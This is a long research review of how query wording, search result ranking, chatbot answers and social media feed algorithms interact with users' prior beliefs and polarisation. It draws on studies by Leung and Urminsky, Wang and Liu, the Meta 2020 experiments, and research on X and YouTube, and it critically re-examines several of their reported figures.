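A user's bias and a search engine's can interact within a single search, without the many rounds of retraining that a feedback loop needs. Eugina Leung, who studies marketing at Tulane University, noticed this while shopping for cold medicine. The query "cold medicine side effects" brought up far more alarming results than "best medicine for cold symptoms", Leung recalls in an interview for *Scientists show how you’re unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* (Dolan, 2025), though the engine had answered both queries properly.

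Leung and Urminsky (2025) followed this up with 21 studies and 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They separate confirmation bias in the questions people ask from confirmation bias in how people weigh the evidence. A search engine could offset bias that is mostly in the questions by showing broader results, but this would achieve little if the bias is mostly in how people weigh evidence, because they would discount results that contradict their view.

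### How prior views enter the query

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a query they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated each query's direction from 1 to 7, for example from health risks to health benefits. Leung and Urminsky counted a query as narrow if its rating differed from the midpoint. The share of narrow queries ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the coronavirus, so most people asked a neutral question on every topic.

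The direction of people's queries matched their prior beliefs only loosely, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24 on the six set topics. The correlation reached 0.34 in a second study, in which 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. A correlation of 0.13 means that prior belief accounts for less than 2% of the variation in query direction, and 0.34 means about 12%. The figures are low partly because so many queries are at the midpoint, whatever the searcher believes. Oleg Urminsky says in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that balanced wording may be the most common kind, but that people who depart from it tend to lean towards their own preconceptions.

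Only 8% of the people in the food study said they had worded their query to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* wrongly claims, based on such figures, that 90% of people unknowingly phrase their searches in ways that reinforce their beliefs. Roughly 90% said they were not trying to confirm anything, and most of them probably wrote neutral queries.

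Narrow queries are also common outside the laboratory. Leung and Urminsky took the 73 caffeine searches that people typed into Google at least 1,000 times a month, and coders rated 26% of them as narrow. In the weeks after the 2020 US election, states with a higher Republican vote share had more Google searches for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the same phrases about Biden (r = 0.53). This correlation is not comparable to the correlations of 0.13 to 0.34 for individuals, because it compares whole states, where differences between individuals average out.

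### What a one-sided query does to beliefs

A person who searches for the risks of caffeine and then believes in them may already have believed in them before searching. To separate the effect of the search from that of prior belief, Leung and Urminsky assigned queries at random. Across six studies, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposed phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", uploaded a screenshot and rated their beliefs. In a seventh study, people named a food or drink and wrote their own query, but a custom search engine secretly replaced it with the item's name plus "health benefits" or "health risks".

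The last two columns of the table give the gap between the two groups' beliefs after the search, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Narrow queries | Correlation between prior view and query | Gap after Google results | Gap after ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (as printed) |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
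| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Food or drink of one's choice | not reported | 0.34 | 0.35 (recalculated) | not tested |

The recalculated figure replaces a printed value of 1.97, which cannot be right. The reported t value of 4.51 with 674 people implies a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between the group averages of 4.30 and 3.62. Dividing the 0.68-point difference by 1.97 also gives about 0.35, so the article probably printed the standard deviation in place of the effect size. The effect is real but ordinary in size, and it is the most realistic of the seven because people picked the subject themselves.

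Participants might have used the phrase they had to type to guess what the researchers wanted. Leung and Urminsky checked this by showing 251 people identical, balanced results under three different search phrases about caffeine. Beliefs did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.52), which indicates that the search results, rather than the phrases alone, had changed people's minds.

For the ChatGPT column, 774 people each read an answer that ChatGPT 3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, had given to one of the same opposed phrases. The printed gap of 0.1 for caffeine is also doubtful, because Leung and Urminsky report p < 0.001 for every topic, and with roughly 97 people in each group, that would take a gap of about 0.5. The gaps on the other three topics were around 0.5, which is larger than Google's for crime, about equal for gas prices and much smaller for nuclear energy.

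These answers acknowledged the other side. The one about caffeine's benefits, for example, ended by warning of insomnia, nervousness and an upset stomach. Urminsky suggests that people respond to the relative weight of the evidence they read, so a brief caveat after several paragraphs in the other direction has little effect. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not vary the caveat's length or position. But the result shows that mentioning both sides is not enough to cancel the effect of a slanted question.

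People's searches also affected their behaviour. Leung and Urminsky had 346 undergraduates in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered each of them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

### How much of a belief's persistence runs through the query

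Those experiments gave everyone a one-sided search. Most people ordinarily write a neutral one, so the effect across all searchers must be smaller. Leung and Urminsky measured it by following people from prior belief to query to later belief. They asked 751 people how healthy they thought caffeine was and had each write a query. About half then searched Google with their own query, while the rest all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone rated caffeine again afterwards.

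Among people who searched in their own words, those who began one point apart finished 0.64 points apart. The effect of starting views that ran through the direction of the query was 0.045 points, about 7% as large. Among people who all typed the same query, those who began one point apart still finished 0.55 points apart, so most of the disagreement remained.

Leung and Urminsky report that the shared query weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs by 0.14 (p = 0.029), although 0.64 and 0.55 differ by only 0.09. The printed statistics fit a regression that already holds the query's direction constant. If they ran that regression, the 0.045 path through the coded direction has to be added back, and 0.64 + 0.045 − 0.55 is close to 0.14. The shared query would then have removed about a fifth of the link. The 0.14 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.27.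 It is also three times the size of the path through the coded direction, perhaps because coders miss some of the slant in queries that look neutral.

A rough calculation shows how a gap of a full standard deviation in one experiment is consistent with a few per cent in another. In the experiment with assigned queries, people who searched for "benefits" ended up 0.63 points above those who used a balanced query on a seven-point scale, and people who searched for "risks" ended up 0.92 points below. If a quarter of searchers write narrow queries, and all of those queries match the writer's view, the average searcher moves by about 0.2 points, but the minority who write narrow queries can move several times as far.

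### Asking people to correct for it

People might notice the slant in their first results and search again. Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 participants to search about caffeine a second time. The final beliefs of those who searched twice tracked their original beliefs at least as closely (r = 0.73) as those of people who searched once (r = 0.58). With about 65 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from searching again, although the correlation was higher in the group that did.

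One reason may be that people's next query resembles their last. In *The Power of Framing* (2025), researchers filtered the news headlines people saw over several rounds of searching, so that some saw mostly stories about conflict, for example, and others mostly stories about individuals. The headlines influenced later queries, especially the next one, but people's own earlier queries had the strongest influence.

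A more specific reminder had a larger effect. Leung and Urminsky had 431 people search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and asked them to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had searched for the opposite. The two groups ended up 1.67 points apart when the question came after the final ratings, but only 0.87 apart when it came before the search. That cut the gap nearly in half, though Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs* describes this kind of reminder as having only a small effect. The reminder would be hard to use in practice because the researchers knew the query, named its opposite and asked at the right moment, and a general warning on a search page could do none of that. Some participants may also have moderated their answers because they took the question as a hint that they should.

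### Broadening the results

Leung and Urminsky therefore changed what the search engine returned. Participants typed whatever they liked into a custom engine, which selected the Google results to fetch without their knowledge. When 333 people searched for caffeine's effects on health, those who got results about benefits viewed caffeine most favourably afterwards, followed by those who got a balanced set. Those who got results about risks, or the results for their own query, viewed it least favourably.

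The researchers repeated the test on how mental abilities change with age. The issue was topical because Joe Biden was still running for re-election, though they did not mention him. Among 770 people, those who saw results for their own query rated the change at 3.28 on average, compared with 3.88 for those who saw a balanced set. A milder version of the remedy kept every other result from the person's own caffeine query and replaced the rest with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". It raised the average from 4.22 to 4.72 among 193 people. This result is less certain (p = 0.036) because a technical fault cut recruitment short.

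The chatbot version reused the question about age. Each of 793 people wrote a query and got a ChatGPT answer of up to about 250 words. For half of them, ChatGPT had hidden instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer (narrow). For the others, it had hidden instructions to give a balanced view with pros and cons and several perspectives (broad). Average beliefs were 3.40 after the narrow answers and 3.98 after the broad ones, a gap of about 0.39 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.42 found with the search engine on the same topic, and hidden instructions are far easier to change than a ranking algorithm.

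People did not rate the broader material as significantly less useful or relevant in any of the four experiments. This challenges the assumption that users want the closest possible match to their search terms. But each participant saw only one version, so they could not compare the two, and they were being paid to learn about the topic in general. Someone with a specific need may judge differently. Leung and Urminsky give the example of a person who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours and would gain nothing from its height. They suggest an optional "Search Broadly" button. In a survey of 101 people, 84% expressed interest in it, but this is a poor guide to how many would use it.

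An early AI-assisted version of Microsoft's Bing rewrote some queries before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing did not rewrite queries consistently, and in a study of 296 people the effect persisted for caffeine.

Leung and Urminsky describe all of this as belief updating, but the experiments with broader results do not quite show that people relied less on their prior views. If they had, people who began with a favourable opinion of caffeine should have become less favourable and sceptics more favourable, and the average could have stayed the same. But the average opinion became more favourable each time, probably because people's own queries tended to bring up discouraging pages. In a separate analysis, Leung and Urminsky found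 that common caffeine searches on Google return more negative results than a balanced query. A slant that everybody receives is closer to the search engine manipulation effect than to results that reflect each person's beliefs. The comparison of people's own queries with a shared one remains the better evidence, and its effect was small.

### Whether broader results are more accurate

These experiments did not check beliefs against a correct answer, so they cannot show whether people who changed their minds moved closer to the truth. The broad chatbot had instructions to present pros and cons whatever the evidence. If the evidence pointed one way, its answer would mislead people, as an evenly split results page would, but the experiments would still count any change in readers' beliefs as an update.

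Urminsky accepts a version of this objection. Broadening helps only when the additional sources are as good as the original ones, and someone who asks where Barack Obama was born gains nothing from pages claiming it was Kenya. Leung and Urminsky add that where misinformation is common, broadening would show some users more of it and others less, depending on what they searched for.

Search does not always entrench errors, even when nothing is done to broaden it. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports an experiment on misinformation about South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, the Korean community in Japan. The researchers told some people to search for confirmation of what they were inclined to believe. Searching reduced false belief on average whatever the aim, and the reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and searched to confirm it. However,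 searching also made participants' attitudes towards Koreans more negative. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett and colleagues, 2023), which Wang and Liu cite, reports that searching can instead make people more likely to believe misinformation. The effect of searching on accuracy seems to depend on what information is available to find.

For this reason, rewriting a slanted query into a neutral one may be safer than forcing a balanced page. If nine of the ten best sources on caffeine are reassuring, the engine can return all nine for "caffeine health effects". A search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" is a request for both, and a page that alternates between two lists fixes the proportions in advance. With either approach, the engine still has to decide which sources are best.

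### When the results page has a slant of its own

Leung and Urminsky studied bias that comes from how people word their queries. Wang and Liu removed this source of bias in their experiment on zoos, homework, school uniforms and social networks, which involved 1,321 people who already had opinions. Participants chose from 14 ready-made queries, but their choice did not affect the search results. Their views could therefore affect only which results they opened and how they judged them.

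Each of the three searches returned ten results. Some pages had five agreeable and five opposing results, with one group placed before the other. Others had eight results on one side and two on the other, with the two in eighth and tenth place. On other pages, the researchers hid four of the five agreeable results until the user chose to reveal them. The table describes the first search, when no earlier page could have influenced the users. The share of clicks on agreeable results is calculated from Wang and Liu's figures.

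| Results page | Agreeable results out of ten | Average clicks | Share of clicks on agreeable results | People who opened both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced order | 5 | 3.97 | 50% | 93% |
| Agreeable first | 5 | 3.80 | 65% | 67% |
| Opposing first | 5 | 5.30 | 48% | 91% |
| Mostly agreeable | 8 | 3.62 | 85% | 27% |
| Mostly opposing | 2 | 3.55 | 9% | 27% |
| Agreeable results hidden | 5 | 3.54 | 21% | 62% |

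When opposing results were placed first instead of agreeable ones, the share of clicks going to agreeable results fell from 65% to 48%. If position alone determined what people opened, it should have fallen to 35%. People opened about 2.5 agreeable results in either order, but they opened about 2.8 opposing results when those came first, compared with 1.3 when they came lower down. So putting opposing results first led people to open more of them without opening fewer agreeable ones.

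This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a user's bias and a page's bias can reinforce or counteract each other. When both favoured the same side, a third of people never opened a result from the other side. When the page favoured the opposing side, people kept clicking until they found something they agreed with, and nearly everyone saw both sides. But 93% of people shown a balanced page also opened results from both sides, and with fewer clicks, so putting opposing results first was no better than mixing them at getting people to see both.

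Few people made the extra effort when agreeable results were near the bottom of the page. On the page with opposing results first, where people did make the effort, the nearest agreeable result was in fourth place. On the mostly opposing page it was in eighth, and only 27% of people opened results from both sides, the same share as on the mostly agreeable page.

All these figures come from people who had to open at least three results per search. On the page with agreeable results first, the three at the top were enough to meet that minimum. Someone at home who opens one link and leaves would almost always read only one side, so the share of people who read both sides is probably much lower in ordinary use.

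Attitudes did not change in the same way as clicks. On a scale from −3 to +3, people moved an average of 0.81 points towards neutral over the three searches, and this did not differ significantly with the number of slanted pages they had seen. Much of this movement may have been unrelated to the search results. Wang and Liu admitted only people who gave a non-neutral opinion, and people selected for scores away from the middle of an imperfect measure tend to score closer to the middle the next time. The strongest opinions softened most, which is consistent with this effect. Participants may also have thought the researchers expected them to change their minds, as Wang and Liu suggest.

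The comparison was not a severe test of slanted results either, because at least one of the three searches in every session returned a balanced page. Timing did appear to matter among people less open to conflicting views. Those who saw their one slanted page in the first search moved 1.27 points towards neutral, and those who saw it in the second moved 0.50. This pattern is hard to explain, and with only 19 to 46 people in each group, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

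Other experiments have found that clicks change more readily than opinions. In a later study, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues found that the search system people used affected how they searched but not how their attitudes changed, which depended on how strong their initial attitudes were and on their level of confirmation bias. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, researchers induced a bias before people searched. Among those given a negative bias, people with poor health literacy opened fewer pages that contradicted their prior belief than an unbiased group did, and people with good health literacy opened more. Beliefs hardly changed in either case.

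### Hiding or labelling agreeable results

The computer scientist Ryen White and colleagues examined people's tendency to open results that match their views in early research that included studies of search logs. According to Wang and Liu, White's team found that this bias can persist even when people see evidence against their beliefs. Logs can show what people open at a larger scale than any laboratory study, but they rarely record what the searcher believed beforehand. Later researchers asked people for their views first and then altered the results page.

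In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021) tried to discourage this tendency. In an experiment with 328 people who held moderate to strong views, they hid some search results behind a warning label, so that reading one took an extra click. This reduced clicks on results that agreed with the participants' views.

Such a design combines two different remedies. A label gives people a reason to reconsider and leaves the decision to them. Hiding a result makes it less convenient to open, which can work even on someone who has not thought about the matter. Rieger and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*. In the first of their preregistered studies, 282 people again engaged less with results that were both labelled and hidden, but the study could not determine whether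 the label or the hiding was responsible. If it was mainly the hiding, the system was steering people more than helping them to judge.

The two pages in Wang and Liu's experiment that favoured the opposing side without removing any results illustrate the trade-off. Hiding four agreeable results cut their share of clicks to 21%, but only 62% of people then opened results from both sides, fewer than on the balanced page, and some people now read only the opposing side instead of only their own. Moving opposing results to the top without hiding anything left clicks almost evenly divided. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) investigated the gentler option of labelling results as against, neutral or in favour and explaining the labels, so that users can see the balance of a page before choosing what to read.

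Hiding results also requires knowing what the user thinks. The researchers could ask, but a search engine would have to infer it from past searches or the wording of the query, and a wrong guess would hide the pages that challenged the user. Broadening the results doesn't require this knowledge, which is a considerable practical advantage.

### When the two biases combine

Leung and Urminsky argue that a prior view can strengthen itself through a query only if it influences the wording, the engine returns different results for different wordings, and the belief is open to change. If any of these conditions fails, the effect should disappear. For example, everyone may type the same words during a major news event. On some topics, the engine returns the same balanced pages whatever people type, and people with strong political commitments may keep their views whatever they read.

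As with the filter bubble, these conditions conflict, because people with strong views may write the most slanted queries, but their views can shift the least. The effect should be greatest on subjects such as caffeine, where people have a mild hunch and no stake in defending it. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine for roughly that reason, so their results are a poor guide to searches about abortion or immigration.

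A mistaken expectation can narrow a search in the same way an opinion can. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people who looked for live events through an AI chat asked for the kinds of event they assumed were available. They saw a narrower part of the catalogue and more often asked for things it did not contain.

Differences in design explain much of why beliefs moved in some experiments and not in others. Leung and Urminsky assigned queries that changed nearly the whole page of results, on questions of fact or prediction. Wang and Liu mostly rearranged pages that contained both sides, required people to read at least three results, and asked about matters of value on which every participant had already taken a position. The order of results may matter less when both sides are on the page, as in the experiment by Draws and colleagues, where ranking did not significantly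 change the average size of attitude change. Algorithmic and human bias combine most strongly when both favor the same side, so that a person can stop early having seen only that side.

It is still uncertain whether they then produce more than the sum of their separate effects. To find out, researchers would have to show both balanced and slanted pages to neutral and opinionated people. Wang and Liu excluded neutral people, and most of Leung and Urminsky's experiments compared averages without regard to what each person already believed. Their comparison of people's own queries with a shared one comes closest to the needed test, because it measured how strongly prior views carried through under each. Letting people choose their own words made prior views count for more, by between almost nothing and a quarter of a point for every point of initial disagreement.

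## Whether changing a feed changes its users, and whether it can be undone

People may use the same feed for years, whereas a search takes a few minutes. To find out whether a feed's ranking changes people's views, researchers have to alter the feeds of real users and survey those users weeks later. The best-known early experiment switched the algorithm off and found no political effect, but later experiments that switched an algorithm on, or moved particular kinds of post up or down, found effects.

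### Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments on Meta's platforms. One gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others with the usual algorithmic one (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The changes lasted from late September to late December. Meta recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of people's feeds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

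The researchers expected chronological feeds to reduce both polarisation over policies and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The chronological feed changed what people saw considerably. On Facebook, 48.1% of its content came from like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the algorithmic feed, and 18.7% came from opposing sources, compared with 20.7%. Both shares were lower because people saw more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. They also saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and almost half as much uncivil content, and they spent much less time on both platforms. But neither kind of polarisation changed significantly, nor did political knowledge or turnout.

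Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which made people slightly less informed about the news but no less polarised. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

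### What the null result rules out

None of these three experiments changed affective polarisation by more than about 0.03 standard deviations, whereas it had grown by 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. Cunningham (2023) argues that social media could still have had a large effect overall, because the average participant answered the survey after only about six weeks and the experiments did not change what participants' friends and relatives saw. Given these limits, Cunningham guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times the measured one. Ten times 0.03 is 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to the rise of about 0.33 between 2008 and 2020 if polarisation grew at a steady pace. The experiments therefore do not rule out that social media caused most of the recent growth.

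Cunningham doubts that it did, for other reasons. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and it has not risen consistently in other countries.

Cunningham describes the experiments as a 15% cut in political content, but the chronological feed showed people more politics. It also showed them more untrustworthy content and less uncivil content. If the increase in untrustworthy content made people more hostile and the decrease in uncivil content made them less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

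The comparison group's algorithm was also unusual for part of the study, because Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feeds, so readers of the study might overestimate how well the ordinary algorithm limits misinformation. This criticism is about what people saw and does not explain why their attitudes stayed the same.

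Ranking may also have indirectly influenced people with chronological feeds. Iyer reports that the researchers suggested these people still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that the experiment also could not capture any effect of ranking on what people post.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney critique of a later Meta-backed paper, notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Results from 2020 are therefore an uncertain guide to Facebook now.

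Even if it had been carried out perfectly, this experiment would have tested only the effect of taking the algorithm away from people it might already have influenced, because its participants already used the platforms.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

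The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the people who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay. Of those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results group people by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, so they slightly understate the effect of actually using a feed.

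The table gives the average for each group after seven weeks. Differences are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Difference | Kept algorithm on | Switched algorithm off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
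| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |

The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime, and the investigations were criminal investigations into Donald Trump. All four differences from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none from switching it off were. On an index combining every question about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

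A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the two effects differ. If switching off fully reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. On the combined index they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.05 (calculated from the published figures), so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The question about Trump is weaker evidence on its own, because the sum there is 4.5 points with a standard error of 2.7.

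After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same views as people who had used it all along. For example, about 41% of both groups expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, and those who switched it off stayed near that level. These results are consistent with the algorithm changing opinions within weeks and the change lasting. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

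### How a followed account can preserve the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They first compared the two feeds, using a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27.3% in the algorithmic ones, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm therefore moved the mix to the right, but liberal posts were still more common than conservative ones.

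This slant may not have been intentional. Posts in the algorithmic feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological ones. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the most engaging political posts on X happened to be more conservative at the time. If so, the same kind of ranking could favour the left in another country or period.

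People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not significantly more liberal accounts or news outlets. Conservative accounts probably made up an average of 11.7% of the accounts this group followed, compared with 8.0% among people who stayed on the chronological feed. The article describes these figures as the likelihood of following any conservative account, but the margin of error is too small for a yes-or-no measure in groups of this size, and another chart in the article labels the measure a share.

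These new follows also changed the chronological feed. The extension recorded both feeds, whichever one a person used. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Posts by conservative activists were 6.1 points more common. Someone who returned to chronological order would therefore not get their old feed back.

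The 9-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.5. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, and if about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the comparison includes only roughly 150 people from that group. Feeds saved before the experiment showed no such difference, which makes faulty random assignment less likely.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that follows persist from the behaviour of long-standing users of the algorithm, who kept following the same kinds of account after they switched it off. The study did not observe when or why those users had first followed those accounts.

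Other research suggests that follows are hard to undo. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on people who followed sources of misinformation, did not change which accounts they followed. The effect of past behavior on recommendations may fade faster, as it did for the bots that switched to moderate videos on YouTube.

### Who changed their minds

The effects on X appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Yet the algorithm changed the political mix of Democrats' feeds more, raising the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, compared with a rise from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents.

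The group with the smaller change in exposure therefore had the larger change in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people already sympathetic to conservative messages were easier to persuade. If so, the effect depended on both the algorithm's slant and the user's. The conservative share of posts may also be the wrong measure, because the algorithm showed both groups more activists from their own side, and for Republicans this may have mattered more than the small shift in the overall mix. The sample was too small to test differences between parties reliably, and very few Democrats were ever likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable.

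The asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off could also reflect who had chosen each feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree, and they used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, but they could not reweight for traits they had not measured. For example, people who want control over what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it.

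Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave a platform. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow, so it should have effects that switching off the algorithm does not. They cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. But Cunningham had already questioned that result. About half of the effect came from a question about how often people saw news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and affective polarisation did not change significantly. In the 2020 election, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

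### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, but *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a single change. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feeds on X as they read. *Science* published the results in 2025.

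A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days, and then the feeds of a randomly chosen group were changed for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In another, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that fitted the user's views, which raised exposure by 23%.

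Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers found no significant difference between the parties. 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

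The two effects are similar in size, although the changes in exposure differed greatly. Participants looked at about 158 posts a day, and about 17 of them (10.6%) were hostile. Cutting hostile posts by 91% removes about 15 a day, while increasing them by 23% adds about 4. Each added post may have had a larger effect because the researchers selected it to fit the user's views, or the true effects may differ in size, since both intervals are wide.

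Two degrees is a small change, but it is about three times the largest effect in the Meta experiments. In Cunningham's figures, a rise of about 25 degrees in affective polarisation equals 1.08 standard deviations, so two degrees equal roughly 0.09. The different result is plausible because the extension removed nearly all the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas Facebook's chronological feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content.

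These participants had already been using X's algorithmic feed, and reducing one kind of content still changed their feelings within a week, so at least some effects of a feed seem reversible. The mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose could explain why this worked when returning to chronological order did not. A chronological feed shows everything that followed accounts post, but the extension moved down hostile posts even from those accounts. The comparison is only suggestive, because Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on policy and current events but not in feelings about the parties.

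Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the change in warmth may not have lasted. Anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale while people read the calmer feed, but a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

The study also found no significant fall in engagement, but it was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a company making this change. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If that difference is real, it amounts to a loss of about a sixth of all likes.

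### Slanted recommendations in a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* came closer to testing a filter bubble. The researchers built a YouTube-like website, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, everyone began with an assigned video, then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video the person had just watched and one from the other.

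Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system led conservatives to choose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often and liberals to choose them 6 points more often. Under both systems, people chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random.

Random choice alone would have produced a difference of about 12 points. Someone who picked at random from the slanted lists would choose the first video's side 75% of the time at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The slant fades because choosing one video from the other side reverses it. Unlike a follow list, a system that copies only the latest choice therefore retains little effect from earlier ones.

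Attitudes hardly changed. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. In most groups they detected no effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 points and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05 points. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, and those whose videos became increasingly extreme did not end up with detectably different views from the rest.

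The first video had a clearer effect on moderates. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal videos afterward than those who started with a liberal one, and they ended up slightly more conservative. With balanced recommendations, the researchers could not detect either difference. The slanted system seems to have prolonged the first video's influence, as new follows may have done on X, but only for the length of a session.

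That session lasted 23 minutes on average. People could like or save videos, but they could not build up subscriptions that would shape what they saw the next week. The recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history. The experiments are good evidence against rapid mass persuasion by slanted recommendations, but they could not have detected the kind of persistence that Gauthier and colleagues describe.

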